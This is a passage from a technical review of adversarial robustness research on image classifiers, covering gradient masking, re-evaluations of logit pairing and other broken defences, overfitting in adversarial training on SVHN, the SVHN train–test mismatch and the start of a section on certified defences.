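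The group distinguished three ways a defence can mask gradients and found an attack for each. Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker can run this step normally when computing the model's answer, but replace it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Often it is enough to treat the step as leaving its input unchanged, which is one of the methods Schott and colleagues used against rounded digits. Other defences behave randomly, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. A third kind of defence processes the image in a long loop, through which gradients shrink almost to zero or grow extremely large. The attacker then rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient bypasses the loop.

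Gradient masking often shows up in a defence's published results, before anyone has built a better attack. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- An attacker with no perturbation limit still fails on some images.
- Random changes fool the model where gradient attacks don't.
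- Raising the limit does not raise the attacker's success rate.

If a gradient attack works properly, an attacker with full access to the model should succeed at least as often as one without access, because the first can do everything the second can. The attack should also always succeed when there is no limit on how much the image can change, because the attacker could replace it with a picture of something else.

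The problem seen in the 2018 defences still occurs. In the 2025 *PRBench* comparison, a CIFAR-10 network seemed moderately robust under PGD but had no robustness to the Carlini–Wagner attack.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Logits are the scores that a network gives to each class before it converts them to probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, suggested training a network to give an image and its adversarial version similar logits. Adversarial training teaches a network that a cat and an altered cat are both cats, but not that they are the same picture. Kannan and colleagues added this information through a second term in the loss:

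J(θ) + (λ/m) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖²

J is the usual loss on a batch of clean and adversarial images, m is the number of pairs, f gives the logits, and x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version of image xᵢ. λ sets the strength of the pairing. On MNIST, any value from about 0.2 to 1 worked.

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported better robust accuracy than adversarial training on three datasets. Accuracy rose from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST, at a perturbation limit of 0.3, and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, at 12/255. The largest gain was on ImageNet, from 3.9% to 27.9% at 16/255, but the attacker there had to make the network give a particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing just any error. The attacks were short, with 40 PGD steps on MNIST and at most 10 on the other two datasets.

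Kannan and colleagues also tried two methods that need no adversarial examples during training and so take little more computation than ordinary training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two random training images similar, even if one shows a 3 and the other a 7. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both add random noise to the training images. To the group's surprise, logit squeezing reached 86.4% on MNIST and clean logit pairing 39.1% on SVHN. Training with noise alone gave about 25% on MNIST. They took this as a hint that other simple changes might also improve robustness, but it could equally have meant that the attack was weak.

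In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan's group had released. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly lowered its accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen wrong answer 98.6% of the time. When any wrong answer counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. The attack needed more steps because the loss around many images was bumpy.

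This result doesn't quite refute the 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published scores came from other networks, which Kannan's group had not released. The released network had also learned its classes from clean images, with adversarial images used only in the pairing term, whereas Kannan's group mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training.

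### Logit pairing under 10,000 restarts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods, as well as adversarial logit pairing combined with adversarial training. They attacked 1,000 test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and reported every network's robust accuracy under a standard PGD attack and a much stronger one. On MNIST, the standard attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from one starting point, and the strong attack took 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 random starting points. On the other datasets, the strong attack increased the steps from 10 to 400 and the starting points from 1 to 100. Each cell of the table gives the standard result, then the strong one.

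| Training method | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 16/255 | Tiny ImageNet, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, classes learned from clean images | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Half adversarial, half clean images | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
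| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Adversarial images only | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |

The two methods that need little compute had scored well because the original attack was weak. Under a stronger attack, their scores collapsed on MNIST with the same networks, digits and perturbation limit, so the dataset doesn't explain the drop. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual digits and found many separate peaks. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if the peak is too low to change the network's answer.

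Restarts help because a different starting point may lead to a higher loss. The group recorded the loss that PGD reached from each of the 10,000 points around a digit. A loss above −ln(0.1), about 2.30, guarantees that the attack succeeds, because the network then gives the true digit a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine digits must have a higher one. For some digits, only a few starting points led to a loss that high. If a single run has a 0.1% chance of finding an adversarial example, 10,000 runs are almost certain to find one.

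Small images made this test better. Attacking 1,000 digits from 10,000 starts each, with 200 steps per start, takes two billion gradient computations per network, which is practical only when the network is tiny. On larger images, testers usually have to use far fewer restarts, so they are more likely to miss a bumpy loss.

Adversarial logit pairing matched adversarial training on MNIST, with 88.9% robust accuracy under the strong attack, even when the network learned its classes from clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, the same method kept only 0.8%, compared with 16.3% for adversarial training. Since both attacks were strong, the most likely explanation is that MNIST was easy. The comparison is imperfect because the networks and attack limits also differed, and the Tiny ImageNet attacks aimed at particular wrong answers in both training and testing.

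There is little evidence that logit pairing improves on adversarial training on MNIST. Under the strong attack, pairing raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.9% when half the images were adversarial, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7% when all of them were. With only 1,000 test images, chance could explain much of either difference. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, pairing raised accuracy by three to four points when half the images were adversarial and made almost no difference when all of them were. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even these gains were real or arose because pairing made the loss harder for the attack to maximise.

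They also tested a Tiny ImageNet network that Kannan's group had released, and its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Because both figures come from the same network, they are stronger evidence that the original attack was weak than the ImageNet comparison of 27.9% with 0.6%.

### Thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020

The share of designers who tried adaptive attacks on their own defences rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still lowered the robustness of all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They re-tested two of them on MNIST and none on SVHN. The table gives those two and, for comparison, three re-tested only on CIFAR-10.

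| Defence | Images and limit | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier | MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | above 0% even at a limit of 0.5 | below 5% |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | above 0% even at a limit of 25/255 | below 5% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | MNIST, L0 | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | about 50% with 15 pixels changed |
| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% |
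| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | about 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | about 50% | 32% |
| Diverse ensemble | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |

The generative classifier by Li and colleagues is related to the ABS method, which redraws each digit. For every class, one network turns the image into ten random codes. Two other networks turn each code back into an image and a label, and the classifier combines four terms into a score for the class. A detector then rejects images with unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that only the term for the label differed much between classes. PGD aimed at this term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both datasets. After they modified the attack to evade the detector too, each altered digit succeeded 90%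 of the time, and 100% once they fixed the random codes.

While looking for this attack, they noticed that the MNIST classifier got an unmodified digit wrong 5% to 10% of the time just because of its random codes. An attacker could therefore submit the same digit repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake. At a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake exceeds 50% after 14 attempts. This explains why random noise with many restarts, normally a very poor attack, had cut the classifier's accuracy below 50%.

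Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether similar attacks would work on ABS. Their main attack would not apply directly, because ABS has no network that turns codes into labels.

Bafna and colleagues designed the sparse Fourier defence for attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. It breaks an image into waves, keeps only the strongest ones, rebuilds the image from them and classifies the result. Their claim of over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels was implausible, because Jacobsen and colleagues needed to change only 26 on average to turn one digit into another. Bafna's group made its adversarial examples against a network without the Fourier step. Tramèr and colleagues included this step in the model they attacked, and changing fewer than 14.8 pixels was then enough to cause errors on half of the digits. This is no better than an undefended network, for which the figure is 15.

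The classifier was no more robust than an undefended network, so robustness can't explain its low agreement with people on the digits that Jacobsen and colleagues altered.

Both defences seemed robust on MNIST because the original tests used a weak attack, and both failed under stronger attacks on the same digits. The generative classifier did no better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. High robust accuracy is possible on MNIST, but these defences did not achieve it.

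The re-tests on CIFAR-10 show the same cause. k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off. Its designers intended this to make the gradient useless. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near the image. For ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, averaging gradients over 40 random deletions was enough. Some of ME-Net's robustness was real, though, because the group could not bring its classifier's accuracy below 10% even when they attacked it without the deletion step.

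Both defences made adversarial training less effective. A network of the same type scores over 40% at this limit with adversarial training alone, compared with 32% when ME-Net is added and 0.16% when k-winners-take-all is added. Adversarial training uses an attack to generate its examples, so when a defence hinders that attack, the network trains on weak examples and never learns to withstand strong ones.

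### How to tell when an attack is strong enough

The measured robustness of the diverse ensemble, several networks trained to disagree about the wrong answers, depended heavily on the attack's settings. The ensemble's designers had used ten PGD steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell further to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250, and 7% when they repeated the attack three times. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced it to 0%.

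Testing at a large perturbation limit is a simpler check. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.5 for an ensemble based on error-correcting codes. No classifier can score more than about 10% at that limit, because an attacker can turn every image grey. Whatever the dataset, a score of 40% means that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that must exist. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to an unnecessary series of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients unstable. After they removed it and strengthened the attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031 fell from a claimed 57% to below 5%.

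Researchers can't prove that no better attack exists, but they can check whether more effort lowers accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 55% to 37% for the stronger version of Yin and colleagues' defence, which uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues then doubled the number of PGD steps and added ten restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more point. Because the design was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, they considered another large drop unlikely. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost less than two points of accuracy in almost four years of public attacks. By contrast, accuracy with logit squeezing fell from 70.6% to 39.0% when Mosbach and colleagues changed only the size and number of the attack's steps.

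Neither re-evaluation of logit pairing included SVHN, and the published SVHN scores come from attacks with ten PGD steps. The 39.1% accuracy under attack reported for clean logit pairing is hard to believe, because the same method kept less than 5% on each of the three datasets that Mosbach and colleagues tested. The 46.9% for adversarial logit pairing may be partly real, but its lead of 2.5 points over adversarial training is smaller than the errors that short attacks caused in the MNIST scores.

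## SVHN as a test of adversarial training: unstable training and unequal data

SVHN and CIFAR-10 have the same image size and number of classes, and researchers usually attack both at an L∞ limit of 8/255. A method tuned on CIFAR-10 will therefore run on SVHN unchanged, but training often fails. Some networks never learn to tell the digits apart, and others become robust and then lose that robustness, either within one epoch or slowly over many. SVHN scores also depend on whether a team trained on the dataset's optional extra set, which is seven times as large as the standard training set.

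### Training that stalls at a single answer

Adversarial training on SVHN sometimes produces a network that predicts the same digit for every image. No attack can change that prediction, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and both equal the share of test images that show that digit. This share can be fairly high on SVHN because house numbers contain many 1s. According to *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020), the most common digit makes up 20% of the test images and the rarest 6%. On CIFAR-10, every class makes up 10%.

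The loss function suggests how a network gets stuck there. A network that ignores the image does best by giving each digit a probability equal to that digit's share of the training data, which for SVHN gives an average cross-entropy loss of about 2.23. Early in training, the network has only weak clues to the digit, and a full-strength attack can make these clues misleading. If relying on them raises the loss under attack above 2.23, each update pushes the network to rely on the image less. With ten equal classes the figure is only slightly higher, at 2.30, so the unequal classes are probably not the main reason SVHN is more prone to this failure. Faint digits may matter more, since an attacker can erase some of them even at 8/255.

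Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, avoided the problem on SVHN by raising the perturbation limit steadily from 0 to its full value over the first 5 of 15 epochs. The network first learned to recognise unaltered digits, so it had useful features by the time the attack became strong. Lin (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, similarly increased the attack's step size over the first 5 epochs of one-step training and the first 10 of PGD training.

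A gradual start does not always help. Free adversarial training saves time by using each gradient computation to update both the image and the network. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks this way at a limit of 12/255, all five ended up giving a constant answer, with a clean and robust accuracy of 18.5%. (They attacked a random sample of 1,000 test images, which probably explains why the figure isn't exactly 20%.)

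At 8/255, the same method had an average clean accuracy of 75.3% and an average robust accuracy of 43.2%, with standard deviations of 28.4 and 12.3 points. These figures would result if one of the five networks had stalled at 18.5% and the other four had reached about 89.6% clean and 49.3% robust accuracy. If so, the averages describe none of the five networks, and a team that trained only one could have reported either a good result or a complete failure.

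Always answering "1" gives about 19% accuracy on SVHN, which is also the baseline for judging robust accuracy. One of the methods that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested scored 24.0% on SVHN at 12/255, only about 5 points above that baseline. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it scored 28.9%, which is 19 points better than always naming the same object. Because the SVHN score was so close to the baseline, they didn't report SVHN results for limits above 12/255.

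### One-step training that collapses

Training on FGSM examples takes two passes through the network per batch, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD, but it doesn't work reliably. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a network trained this way can become fairly robust and then lose all of that robustness within a single epoch, which they called catastrophic overfitting.

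Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked such a collapse in one CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 8/255. Around epoch 23 of 30, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had learned to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust, which is an unintended form of gradient masking that arises during training.

FGSM finds the most harmful change only if the gradient is the same throughout the permitted region. To measure how close a network comes to this, the two researchers used gradient alignment, the average over images of

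cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

where η is a random change within the limit. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way at both places, and a value near 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. Alignment is high in a freshly initialised network, which is why FGSM training works at first. During the epoch of the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, which was small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Its output was below zero at most places in an image, so the ReLU function switched those units off. Adding a little random noise switched nearly half of them on. The gradient depends on which units are on, so a tiny change to the image completely changed its direction. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.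 The researchers could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

After a collapse, FGSM takes its single step in a direction that no longer raises the loss much. The network can then classify the training examples easily, so training on them does little to restore its robustness.

Wong and colleagues had recommended starting FGSM from a random point within the limit, and thought this helped because it made the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave a simpler explanation, which is that a random start makes the changes smaller. If the step size is α and the image has d pixel values, the average L2 length of the change is at most

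√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

For the recommended α = 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for ordinary FGSM. A linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances, so the attack works better. At a limit of 8/255, the random start has the same effect on length as reducing the step to about 7/255. Ordinary FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave a robust accuracy of 45.4% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. A full step of 8/255 gave 36.4%. (They stopped training early in all three cases, before a collapse could ruin the network.)

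They also proposed a remedy, GradAlign, which adds a term to the training loss that penalises low gradient alignment. The table compares it with other training methods at 8/255. Each figure is an average over five networks, which the researchers trained to the end and attacked with 50 PGD steps from each of 10 starting points.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, clean | SVHN, robust |
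|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 1.0% |
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 92.4% | 42.1% |
| Free adversarial training | 77.9% | 45.9% | 75.3% | 43.2% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 92.7% | 47.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 91.9% | 52.1% |

FGSM with a random start came within 5 points of ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 but had no robustness on SVHN. Even on CIFAR-10, it worked with perturbations of 9/255 but failed at 10/255. The methods performed about equally well only up to 4/255 on SVHN, compared with 6/255 on CIFAR-10. It is unclear why one-step training collapses sooner on SVHN.

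Even when training doesn't collapse, faster methods lose more robustness on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. GradAlign was 2.5 points behind ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and 10 points behind on SVHN, even though the researchers had raised its penalty weight from 0.2 to 2.5. GradAlign also makes FGSM training about three times slower, so it takes roughly as long as six passes per batch. Two-step PGD takes three passes and did better at 8/255 on both datasets. GradAlign is more useful at larger limits. At 12/255 on SVHN, two-step PGD averaged 14.3%, and results varied widely between networks. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 31.3%, compared with 38.3% for ten-step PGD.

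A collapsed network is easy to overlook from clean accuracy alone. On SVHN, the network with a random start had a clean accuracy of 95.4%, almost as high as after ordinary training and 3.5 points higher than after ten-step PGD training. Running PGD on a single batch of training images is enough to reveal the collapse.

More recent methods avoid the collapse but still trail multi-step training on SVHN. Lin penalises training examples that the one-step attack fails to make harder to classify, because these become more common when a network collapses. At 8/255 on SVHN, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 0% to 41.8% for FGSM with a random start, and from 45.6% to 47.0% for a version with stronger random noise, which had not collapsed without the penalty. Ten-step PGD training reached 54.0%, 7 points above the better of the two. On CIFAR-10, the gap was only about 2 points under AutoAttack.

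Lin's comparison includes results from an earlier paper that differ greatly from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results for methods with the same names. On SVHN, free adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 0.01% in Lin's comparison and 43.2% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's, while two-step PGD training had 20.7% and 47.3%, respectively. Both methods are close to failure at 8/255, where small differences in the training settings can determine whether a network collapses.

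### Robustness that fades late in training

Ten-step PGD training avoids catastrophic overfitting at this limit, but a slower form of overfitting still occurs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks for 200 epochs and measured their errors under ten-step PGD throughout. After a certain point, the networks kept improving on attacked training images but got worse on attacked test images. Rice and colleagues called this decline robust overfitting. Ordinary deep networks seldom have this problem, and practitioners usually train them for as long as they can.

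The table gives their results as robust accuracies. The best figure is the highest reached at any point during training, and the final figure is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and limit | Best | Final | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| SVHN, L2 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
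| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The two L∞ figures for CIFAR-10 come from a much wider network than the SVHN figures. With the same 18-layer design as on SVHN, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.3%, about 8 points lower than on SVHN. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study, the gap was only 2 points for ten-step PGD. Both studies used 18-layer ResNets and the same limit, but they differed in training time, learning rate, attack and choice of final network, so any figure for how much easier SVHN is than CIFAR-10 holds only for a particular training recipe.

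Clean accuracy doesn't reveal robust overfitting. On SVHN, it rose by 0.2 points while robust accuracy fell by 6.6. Testing with a stronger attack on the training images would reveal catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because the network really is robust on those images. Detecting robust overfitting requires attacking images outside the training set.

Robust overfitting starts earlier on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, probably because of the training settings. On CIFAR-10, it began soon after epoch 100, when Rice and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from 0.1 to 0.01. On SVHN, they used 0.01 from the start, so the network could fit fine details of the training images straight away. Under the L2 limit, its robust accuracy on test images began to fall after nine epochs. When the learning rate was reduced more smoothly on CIFAR-10, robust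 accuracy still fell, but more smoothly and from a lower peak.

Lin traces both kinds of overfitting to memorisation. In this account, the network becomes extremely confident about certain training images, and once it has memorised the attacked version of an image, it tends to be highly confident about the unaltered version too. This does not explain why memorisation harms robust accuracy so much more than clean accuracy. One possible reason is that a robust network needs more images because it can't use the faint information that Prach and Lampert found in photographs.

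The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, kept the version of the network that did best on them under attack, and got within 0.2 points of the best result on the test set. Penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering the training images did no better. With early stopping, most of the field's apparent progress disappeared. Using the same network and attack, ordinary PGD training had an error of 42.3%, compared with 43.4% for TRADES, a widely used alternative that had seemed clearly better.

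A difference of 6.6 points between two stages of the same training run is larger than many published improvements. Kannan and colleagues, for example, claimed a gain of 2.5 points on SVHN for adversarial logit pairing. Unless researchers choose the final network in the same way for the two methods being compared, such a gain may be due only to when training stopped.

### PGD overstates robustness more on SVHN

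SVHN scores are also more sensitive to the choice of attack than CIFAR-10 scores. Lin's network, trained with ten-step PGD, had a best robust accuracy of 53.5% under twenty-step PGD and 45.5% under AutoAttack, a difference of 8 points. For the CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues tested with the same two attacks, the difference was about 3 points.

The choice of attack can reverse the conclusion about whether a method helps. One of Lin's remedies for memorisation drops training images about which the network is already very confident. At the end of PGD training on SVHN, it raised robust accuracy under PGD from 48.3% to 49.6%, but lowered it under AutoAttack, the stricter test, from 38.5% to 31.2%. The remedy did help in one-step training, where the network without it had collapsed, but robust accuracy was again much lower under AutoAttack (32.2%) than under PGD (47.9%).

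The same collapsed network had a clean accuracy of 98.2%, higher than the 96.6% the thesis reports for ordinary training of an 18-layer ResNet on SVHN. This is surprising because adversarial training almost always lowers clean accuracy, and it is another reason not to take high clean accuracy as a sign that training has gone well.

### Extra images, with and without labels

More training images should reduce robust overfitting, and SVHN has 531,131 extra labelled images from the same source, an unusually large supply. Schmidt and colleagues used them in their experiment on sample size.

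Other teams use part of the extra set. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, added 80,000 randomly chosen extra images, which more than doubled their training set. A second network, trained together with the classifier, generates the changes to the training images. At a limit of 0.05, or 12.75/255, the classifier's accuracy was 96.3% on clean images and 91.5% under FGSM, but only 38.0% under ten-step PGD.

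This 38.0% is almost the same as the 38.3% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion got from PGD training at 12/255 without any extra images. The comparison is weak evidence about either method, because Wang and Yu had the advantages of twice as many images and a weaker attack, but the disadvantage of a slightly larger limit. It also doesn't show the value of the 80,000 images, because measuring that would require training the same network without them.

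Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, made a cleaner comparison. They wanted to know whether extra images need labels at all, since labels are often the expensive part. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the extra images.
3. Run adversarial training on all the images together.

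The classifier in step 1 isn't robust, but it doesn't need to be, because it only labels unaltered images. An ordinary SVHN network gets about 96% of test images right. If it did equally well on the extra set, about 21,000 of the 531,131 labels would be wrong. The extra images are easier, so the true number is probably lower.

Carmon and colleagues also proved that this works in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. An ordinary classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label many more, nearly all of them correctly, so robust learning in this model needs many examples but few of them labelled.

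On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the extra set before training on it. The unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on the kind of test, and restoring the labels added less than 1 point more. Their L∞ test used a limit of 4/255, so its scores shouldn't be compared directly with results at 8/255. The gains are still good evidence that the number of images limits robust accuracy on SVHN, because the same researchers trained with and without the extra set.

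CIFAR-10 has no extra set, so Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from a much larger collection of small photographs. Rice and colleagues combined these images with early stopping and got a best robust accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 53.3% without them. This was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone. But robust accuracy varied a lot from epoch to epoch, and the average at the end of training was 52.9%, no better than early stopping without the extra images.

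More recently, researchers have replaced extra photographs with images from generative models, which learn to produce images resembling their training data. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained such models only on the original training set and reached a robust accuracy of 66.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.7% with a better generator in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Both groups also tested their methods on SVHN. All the information in generated images comes from the training set or the generator's design, so their success suggests that ordinary adversarial training makes poor use of the images it has.

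### Training and test images that differ

A test set should resemble the training set, so that the test measures how well a network handles new images of the same kind. SVHN does not quite meet this condition. In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) compared groups of 10,000 images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the averages and spread of the internal features that a network trained on ImageNet produces for each group. A low value means the groups are similar.

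| Groups compared | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and training | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Training and test | 16.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

On CIFAR-10, training images were as close to test images as to other training images, but on SVHN they were five times further from test images. The difference disappeared when Xiao and colleagues pooled SVHN's training and test sets and divided them again at random. They published the new split as SVHN-Remix and recommend it for work on generative models.

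The SVHN test images appear to be easier than the training images. Xiao and colleagues trained several generative models on the training set, and most of them assigned a higher probability to the test images than to the training images. They suspect that both sets contain the same kinds of image, but that the test set has a larger share of simple ones. Ordinary classifiers had nearly the same loss on the original split and the new one, so people who used SVHN only for classification had little reason to notice the difference.

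Xiao and colleagues did not test robustness, and their result for ordinary classifiers may not apply to robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues found that changes in exposure hardly affected clean accuracy but greatly affected robust accuracy. If SVHN's test images have stronger contrast or plainer backgrounds, for instance, they could be harder to attack without being noticeably easier to classify. Published robust accuracies would then be higher than those measured on new images like the ones in the training set. Repeating PGD training on SVHN-Remix would measure the size of this effect.

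The mismatch also complicates early stopping and the use of extra data, both of which work well on CIFAR-10. Early stopping on images set aside from the training set chooses the network that does best on training-like images, which may not be the one that does best on the official test images. The extra images are easier than the training images, as the test images seem to be, so adding them may help partly by making the training data more like the test data. One could check this by training only on 73,257 images from the extra set, the same number as in the training set. If robust accuracy on the test set rose, the gain from the full extra set would not be due to quantity alone.

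Generated images don't have this advantage, because a generator trained on SVHN's training set imitates that set. A gain on SVHN from generated images would therefore be easier to interpret than a gain from the extra set.

People and programs transcribed SVHN's digits from photographs, so wrong labels are another possible source of error. They can't matter much in the test set. The predictions of the best ordinary network in Lin's thesis differ from the official labels on only 2.6% of test images, and some of these differences must be the network's own mistakes. Wrong labels that a good network's predictions don't match therefore make up less than 2.6% of the test set, and correcting them would raise robust accuracy by about that much at most. Wrong training labels could do more harm. To fit one under attack, a network has to output the wrong digit for every permitted change to the image,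 and some of the changed images may be very similar to correctly labelled ones.

### Published scores at 8/255

The table lists SVHN results for ten-step PGD training at a limit of 8/255, grouped by training data. AugMix and RandAugment alter the existing training images at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, so the network rarely trains on the same picture twice. Clean accuracy is measured at the end of training.

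| Training data | Study | Attack | Clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard images | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | PGD, 50 steps, 10 starts | 91.9% | not reported | 52.1% |
| Standard images | Rice and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 90.0% | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| Standard images | Lin | PGD, 20 steps | 92.8% | 53.5% | 48.3% |
| Standard images | Lin | AutoAttack | 92.8% | 45.5% | 38.5% |
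| Altered with AugMix | Lin | PGD, 20 steps | 93.8% | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| Altered with AugMix | Lin | AutoAttack | 93.8% | 46.3% | 42.7% |
| Altered with RandAugment | Lin | PGD, 20 steps | 93.4% | 54.1% | 52.4% |
| Altered with RandAugment | Lin | AutoAttack | 93.4% | 46.0% | 44.3% |

With the standard images alone, the same training method and limit give scores from 38.5% to 61.0%. Altering the images raises the best score under AutoAttack by less than 1 point and the final score by 4 to 6 points, so on SVHN it helps mainly by reducing robust overfitting. Reporting only final scores would make these alterations look like a substantial improvement, but stopping the original training early gives a higher score than either alteration reaches at the end of training.

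## Certified defences on MNIST and SVHN: why proofs stayed with small images

Lin's SVHN network lost 8 points of robust accuracy when the attack changed from PGD to AutoAttack, and a better attack might lower the score again. Certified robust accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, because it counts only the images for which a proof shows that no change within the size limit can make the network misclassify them. These proofs get harder as images and networks grow. Most early proofs were for MNIST and other small images, and on SVHN they covered changes only up to about a third of the usual limit.

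### What a proof adds to an attack

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that PGD can fail even on a small network. They attacked an image of an 8 at a limit of 0.1, with 200 PGD steps from each of 10 starting points, and the network still classified it as an 8. An exhaustive search then found a change within that limit that made the network classify it as a 2.

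An exact verifier either finds a small change to an image that makes the classifier wrong or proves that none exists. A conservative verifier is faster, but it may fail to find a proof for an image that is in fact robust. Testers also stop exact verifiers after a set time and count unfinished images as failures. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower estimate that understates a defence's robustness when the verifier is weak, whereas testing with a weak attack overstates it.

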